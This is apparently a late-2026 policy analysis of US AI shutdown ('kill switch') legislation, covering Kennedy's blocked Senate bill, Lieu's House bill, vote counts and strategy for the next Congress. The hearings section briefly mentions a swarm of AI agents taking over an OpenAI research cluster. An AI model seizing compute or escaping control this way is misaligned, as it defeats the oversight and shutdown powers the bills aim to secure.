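The day before Senator Kennedy took his AI Emergency Button Act to the floor, senators in both parties expected no AI bill to move. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, who listed Congress's unfinished business, including a budget, and asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" Kennedy promised to use all his power to slow the chamber down and met resistance from both parties, as The New York Sun's *This Republican Senator Wants AI Labs To Create Their Own ‘Kill Switch’* reported.

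On 16 September he asked for unanimous consent to pass the bill without a hearing, a markup or a roll call. He argued that developers had to be able to stop a system that improved itself beyond human control, and that leaving the switch with the companies balanced innovation and public safety. He said he wanted to skip the usual stages because Congress would otherwise never get off its "ice cold, lazy butts", as quoted in The New York Sun.

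Senator Paul objected, which was enough under the Senate's rules to block the bill. According to Anews, he thought Congress should understand the technology better before imposing a broad requirement that might reach search engines and medical software. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence and possible safeguards instead. Kennedy refused because he expected another study to cause more delay. The next day, Paul told reporters it would be "crazy" to regulate a whole industry in a single day on the floor. He wanted to hear from the industry first and debate how the regulation would work.

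Paul had a fair point about procedure, because Kennedy had planned to introduce the bill that day and few senators could have studied it. Kennedy's point about studies was also fair. Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI 'kill switch'* (2026) reports that Chuck Schumer brought legislators and technology executives together three years earlier to sketch a plan for AI, and that Congress has passed no guardrails on AI development since. A study committee with a short deadline and a guaranteed vote might have satisfied both men.

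One senator blocked the bill, though some headlines said the Senate had. There was no vote, so it is unknown how many other senators would have supported it. Kennedy himself told Fox News that there was "no appetite in my caucus" to regulate AI, so he may well have lost a vote too. Thirteen days later, Cruz blocked Warner's bill in the same way.

### The Kill Switch Act in the House

The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, was still in the Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, 18 weeks after Lieu and Moran introduced it. The Associated Press's 4 December survey of AI proposals mentioned no hearing or vote on it.

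Broadband Breakfast names only one cosponsor, Moran, while the FRONTIER Act had 11 by mid-November. The short news article may have left out others, but Lieu would have good reason to advertise a long list of Republicans if he had one.

Representative Guthrie's support is of limited help to the bill. He endorsed the idea that developers should keep a kill switch, but according to MeriTalk, it was Lieu who brought up the Act. Guthrie chairs Energy and Commerce, so he cannot schedule a markup in Homeland Security. He has more say over the FRONTIER Act, which went to his committee and contains a different shutdown power. A Republican who favors kill switches could therefore vote for that one without supporting Lieu's bill.

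Lieu's own position improved on November 18, when House Democrats elected him caucus chair by acclamation. From January, he will be the fourth-ranking member of their leadership, running the party's meetings and helping decide what it promotes. The speaker and majority leader decide which bills reach the floor, but Lieu will see them often.

He has also tried to reassure companies that publish their models. In August he told CNBC that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, though the sponsors might bring them into the alert system later. The text is less clear about large companies that both publish a model and run it as a service, so Meta or Nvidia would probably want the exemption written into the bill.

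### A vote before 3 January

Lieu has wanted the bill to pass in 2026 from the start. On 9 November he told Bloomberg Government that the lame-duck session was long enough to pass it. He had said in October that he doubted Congress could pass a comprehensive AI package in that time, so he was counting on his bill being short and narrow. Guthrie also hoped for some bipartisan AI law before the new members took office.

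Members who have lost their seats or are retiring no longer have to worry about running or funding another campaign. Republicans who want a shutdown law also have a reason to act before January, while they still control both chambers and can shape the text. A bill that passes by then also doesn't have to be reintroduced in the next Congress.

The House could pass the bill in an afternoon under its two-thirds procedure if Speaker Mike Johnson agreed to bring it up. Passing it in the Senate would be much harder. Paul objected to a bill that left companies in control of the switch, so he is unlikely to consent to one that lets the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it. Without his consent, Senate leaders might have to hold two votes to end debate, one on taking up the bill and one on the bill itself, with up to 30 hours of further debate after each. That could take most of a week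 in December, when the Senate also has to finish the defence bill.

The calendar also favours the president. If a bill reached him after 22 December, his ten days to act on it would run past the end of this Congress, and he could block it by not signing it. If it arrived a few days earlier, he could still wait until New Year's Day to veto it, leaving both chambers two days to try to override him.

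### Riding on the defence bill

Putting a duty like Lieu's into a larger bill has a close precedent. In March 2022 Congress required operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyberattacks to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which would also run the kill switch programme. Negotiators had dropped the provision from the defence bill three months earlier, but it became law as part of a spending bill less than three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, when lawmakers did not want to appear careless about cyberattacks.

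In November 2026, the AI provisions most likely to be added to the annual defence bill were about chips. Lau and colleagues report that legislators were circulating language from four bills, one of which would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. The Kill Switch Act is not among the four. Both Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, supported adding chip restrictions. A scandal over Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a suspected Chinese intelligence asset had strengthened the push.

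Chip restrictions would be a success for groups such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which has worked on them for years. But they would bind companies that sell chips or rent out computing power, and an American developer could still train any model it wanted in the United States.

Wiblin argues that presidents find must-pass bills hard to veto because a veto could shut down the government or leave the military without a budget. The budget claim is too strong, since the defence authorisation mostly sets policy and separate bills supply the money. Trump vetoed the authorisation in December 2020, partly because Congress had not repealed a legal protection for social media companies. Congress overrode him by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. Few of the Republicans who voted to override would have defied him over a technology clause alone, so an AI provision may have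 the best chance of surviving a veto as part of a large bill.

The final negotiations are private, so a group may spend a year getting a two-page provision into the bill, then lose it in one evening without ever learning who removed it.

### What Trump has said

Trump has fairly consistently opposed binding rules. In September he dismissed calls to slow AI down, said existing authorities were adequate and praised the companies' self-policing. His June order on AI security rules out using its main section to create licences or permits. The Associated Press reports that he bristles at anything that might hinder an industry he considers vital to competition with other countries and to the stock market.

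None of those statements was specifically about a shutdown power, which he would probably find easier to accept than the groups' other demands. Nobody would need approval to train or release a model, and an official he appointed would decide whether to shut one down. His Commerce Department had already taken two Anthropic models offline in June, so the administration is willing to stop a model when it sees a reason to.

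Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggested to the Associated Press that Democrats fit their proposals to the framework the White House sent Congress in March. In it, the White House asked for laws on child protection, electricity costs, intellectual property, censorship and public education about AI. It did not ask for frontier safety rules, so Democrats would in effect be offering Trump some of the laws he wanted in exchange for those rules. Daniels conceded that it would be hard to do this and still persuade Democratic voters that the law was strong enough.

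### The votes in the next Congress

Wiblin wrote soon after the election that the Democrats had won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats. Later results raised the House figure to 259 by late November, according to The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026), and to 260 after a recount in Minnesota, according to The New Republic's *Democrats Still Aren’t Done Winning the Midterm Elections* (2026).

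That last seat was not yet official in early December. The Rio Times' *Minnesota Recount Flips a US House Seat* (2026) reported that the Democrat led by 317 votes and that a state board would rule on 152 challenged ballots on 8 December. Even if the board moved all of them from him to his opponent, he would win by 13 votes. NBC counted 260 Democrats and 173 Republicans, with two Louisiana seats going to runoffs on 12 December.

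The 56 senators must include independents who sit with the Democrats, such as Sanders, because the Republicans have the other 44. If every member votes, the arithmetic is as follows:

| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed if every Democrat agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 260 | None |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Pass the Senate | 51 | 56 | None |
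| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 | 30 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

Democrats would need 30 House Republicans to override a veto, or 28 if they won both Louisiana runoffs. On Wiblin's older figure, they would have needed 40. The Senate is the harder chamber either way, because they would need 11 Republicans there, a quarter of the total, while 30 is about a sixth of House Republicans.

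Four Republican senators could plausibly support a bill. Hawley has sponsored a testing bill and Kennedy a kill-switch bill, and Wiblin guesses that many more are quietly sympathetic. Kennedy saw no appetite among his Republican colleagues, but he said so before the party lost both chambers. Support for one bill also doesn't carry over to another. Kennedy designed his so that the government would not hold the switch, while Lieu's lets an official order its use.

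Democrats could abolish the Senate's 60-vote threshold by a simple majority, but they would still need 67 Senate votes to override a veto by Trump.

### Why some Democrats might vote no

A bill needs one more Republican vote for every Democrat who opposes it. If five Democratic senators and 20 Democratic representatives voted no, its sponsors would need nine Republican senators to end debate. To override a veto, they would need 50 House Republicans and 16 Republican senators, more than a third of the Republicans in the Senate. It is difficult to see where those 16 senators would come from at present.

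Some Democrats are likely to defect because they disagree about what AI law is for. Lieu rejects slowing AI down, while Sanders and Casar want to pause it. Crowell & Moring report that Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill to prohibit models that can improve themselves until a set of federal safeguards is in place, and that Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed wants to ban superintelligence and AI-designed AI outright. Members who favor a pause or a ban may see a kill switch as a way to avoid doing more. Democrats who won seats in places that usually vote Republican, or who had help from Leading the Future's Democratic affiliate, may think a kill switch goes too far.

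The Kill Switch Act gives authority over AI companies to the Department of Homeland Security, which also runs Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Representative Jason Crow, a Colorado Democrat, spoke in November of people "being terrorized from ICE", and Democrats who plan to spend two years investigating the administration may not want to give the department that authority. Moving it to the Commerce Department, as the FRONTIER Act does, would help a little, but the secretary of commerce also answers to Trump.

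### A separate bill in 2027

A standalone bill would get hearings, a markup and a public argument about the text, which Kennedy's never had. Jeffries, who is in line to become speaker, could lose 42 Democrats and still pass it without Republican votes. Nat Purser, whose institute supports mandatory audits, sees "real dealmaking potential" in the new Congress because the public is more engaged and states keep passing their own laws.

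AI will have to compete for time in Congress with issues that voters rank higher. The Democrats' plan for their first 100 days starts with the cost of living, including votes to reverse Medicaid cuts and restore health insurance tax credits. Tom Suozzi, a centrist from New York, wants the House to spend three-quarters of its time on affordability and the rest on holding the administration to account. That would leave very little time for AI safety, unless its supporters can tie it to affordability or oversight of the administration.

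Several committees also want jurisdiction over AI. Jeffries had not ruled out a special panel on AI, but some incoming chairs were lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdiction. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen wanted a joint committee, but he lost the leadership election to Schumer, who has not taken a position. A single committee could sort out the competing bills, but setting it up would take months.

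Lieu is also drafting a broader bill on testing, auditing and disclosure. Adding the kill switch provision to that bill would improve the provision's chances in the House but probably make the president less likely to sign it. Lieu could keep the two bills separate, so that the narrow one can go ahead if the broad one stalls.

### Hearings with subpoenas

In January the Democrats gain the power to compel testimony and documents, and the president cannot veto a subpoena. Wiblin suggests making company staff say under oath what models they are training, how much computing power they are using, and whether they have run safety tests whose results were too embarrassing to publish. He also wants a full account of an incident in which a swarm of AI agents took over an OpenAI research cluster. Democrats and outside groups already want AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents investigated.

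Hearings would answer Paul's objection that Congress had not heard from the industry, and would give drafters facts they now guess at. But hearings cannot stop a company from doing anything. They also compete with plans to investigate the Trump family's wealth and the administration's dealings with Nvidia, which will attract more media coverage.

Senators have less influence when they confirm nominees, but they could delay a candidate for an AI post until the candidate promised to use the government's existing powers. Wiblin considers this the least important of his suggestions, and a promise made at a confirmation hearing is easy to forget.

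### A bill ready for the next incident

"We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," Mark Warner told the Associated Press in September. If he is right, supporters should have a finished bill ready before that moment comes. Wiblin agrees, and expects that changing Trump's mind or overriding his veto would take an event at least as shocking as the Hugging Face hack.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 shows how fast a prepared bill can move. A Senate committee approved its version of the accounting reform on 18 June, a week before the telephone company WorldCom admitted to a fraud worth billions of dollars. The Senate passed the bill 97–0 on 15 July, and President Bush, who had preferred a milder bill, signed the final version on 30 July. The Kill Switch Act has not reached the stage of committee approval, so its supporters' plan for a crisis depends on getting a markup before the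 crisis happens.

Congress is more organized to respond to an AI crisis than it was in July. In November, House members from both parties started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen members and includes Moran as a co-chair. The caucus plans to work out what caused an AI failure and advise Congress on the response. Moran would then be among the first to explain the next incident to colleagues. That would be useful to him as the sponsor of a bill, but his stake in the bill may make his diagnosis less neutral.

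Waiting is risky. The Hugging Face hack was serious, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed other incidents soon after, but more than four months later Congress had still not acted. The next incident may be worse and still fall outside the bill, as the Hugging Face hack fell outside the draft Lieu already had. Wiblin expects the politics to change completely after a disaster, with an angry public and legislators who know little about AI rallying around a ban on superintelligence. Congress might then pass something much broader than a kill switch, without taking the time to read definitions that people had spent years drafting carefully.
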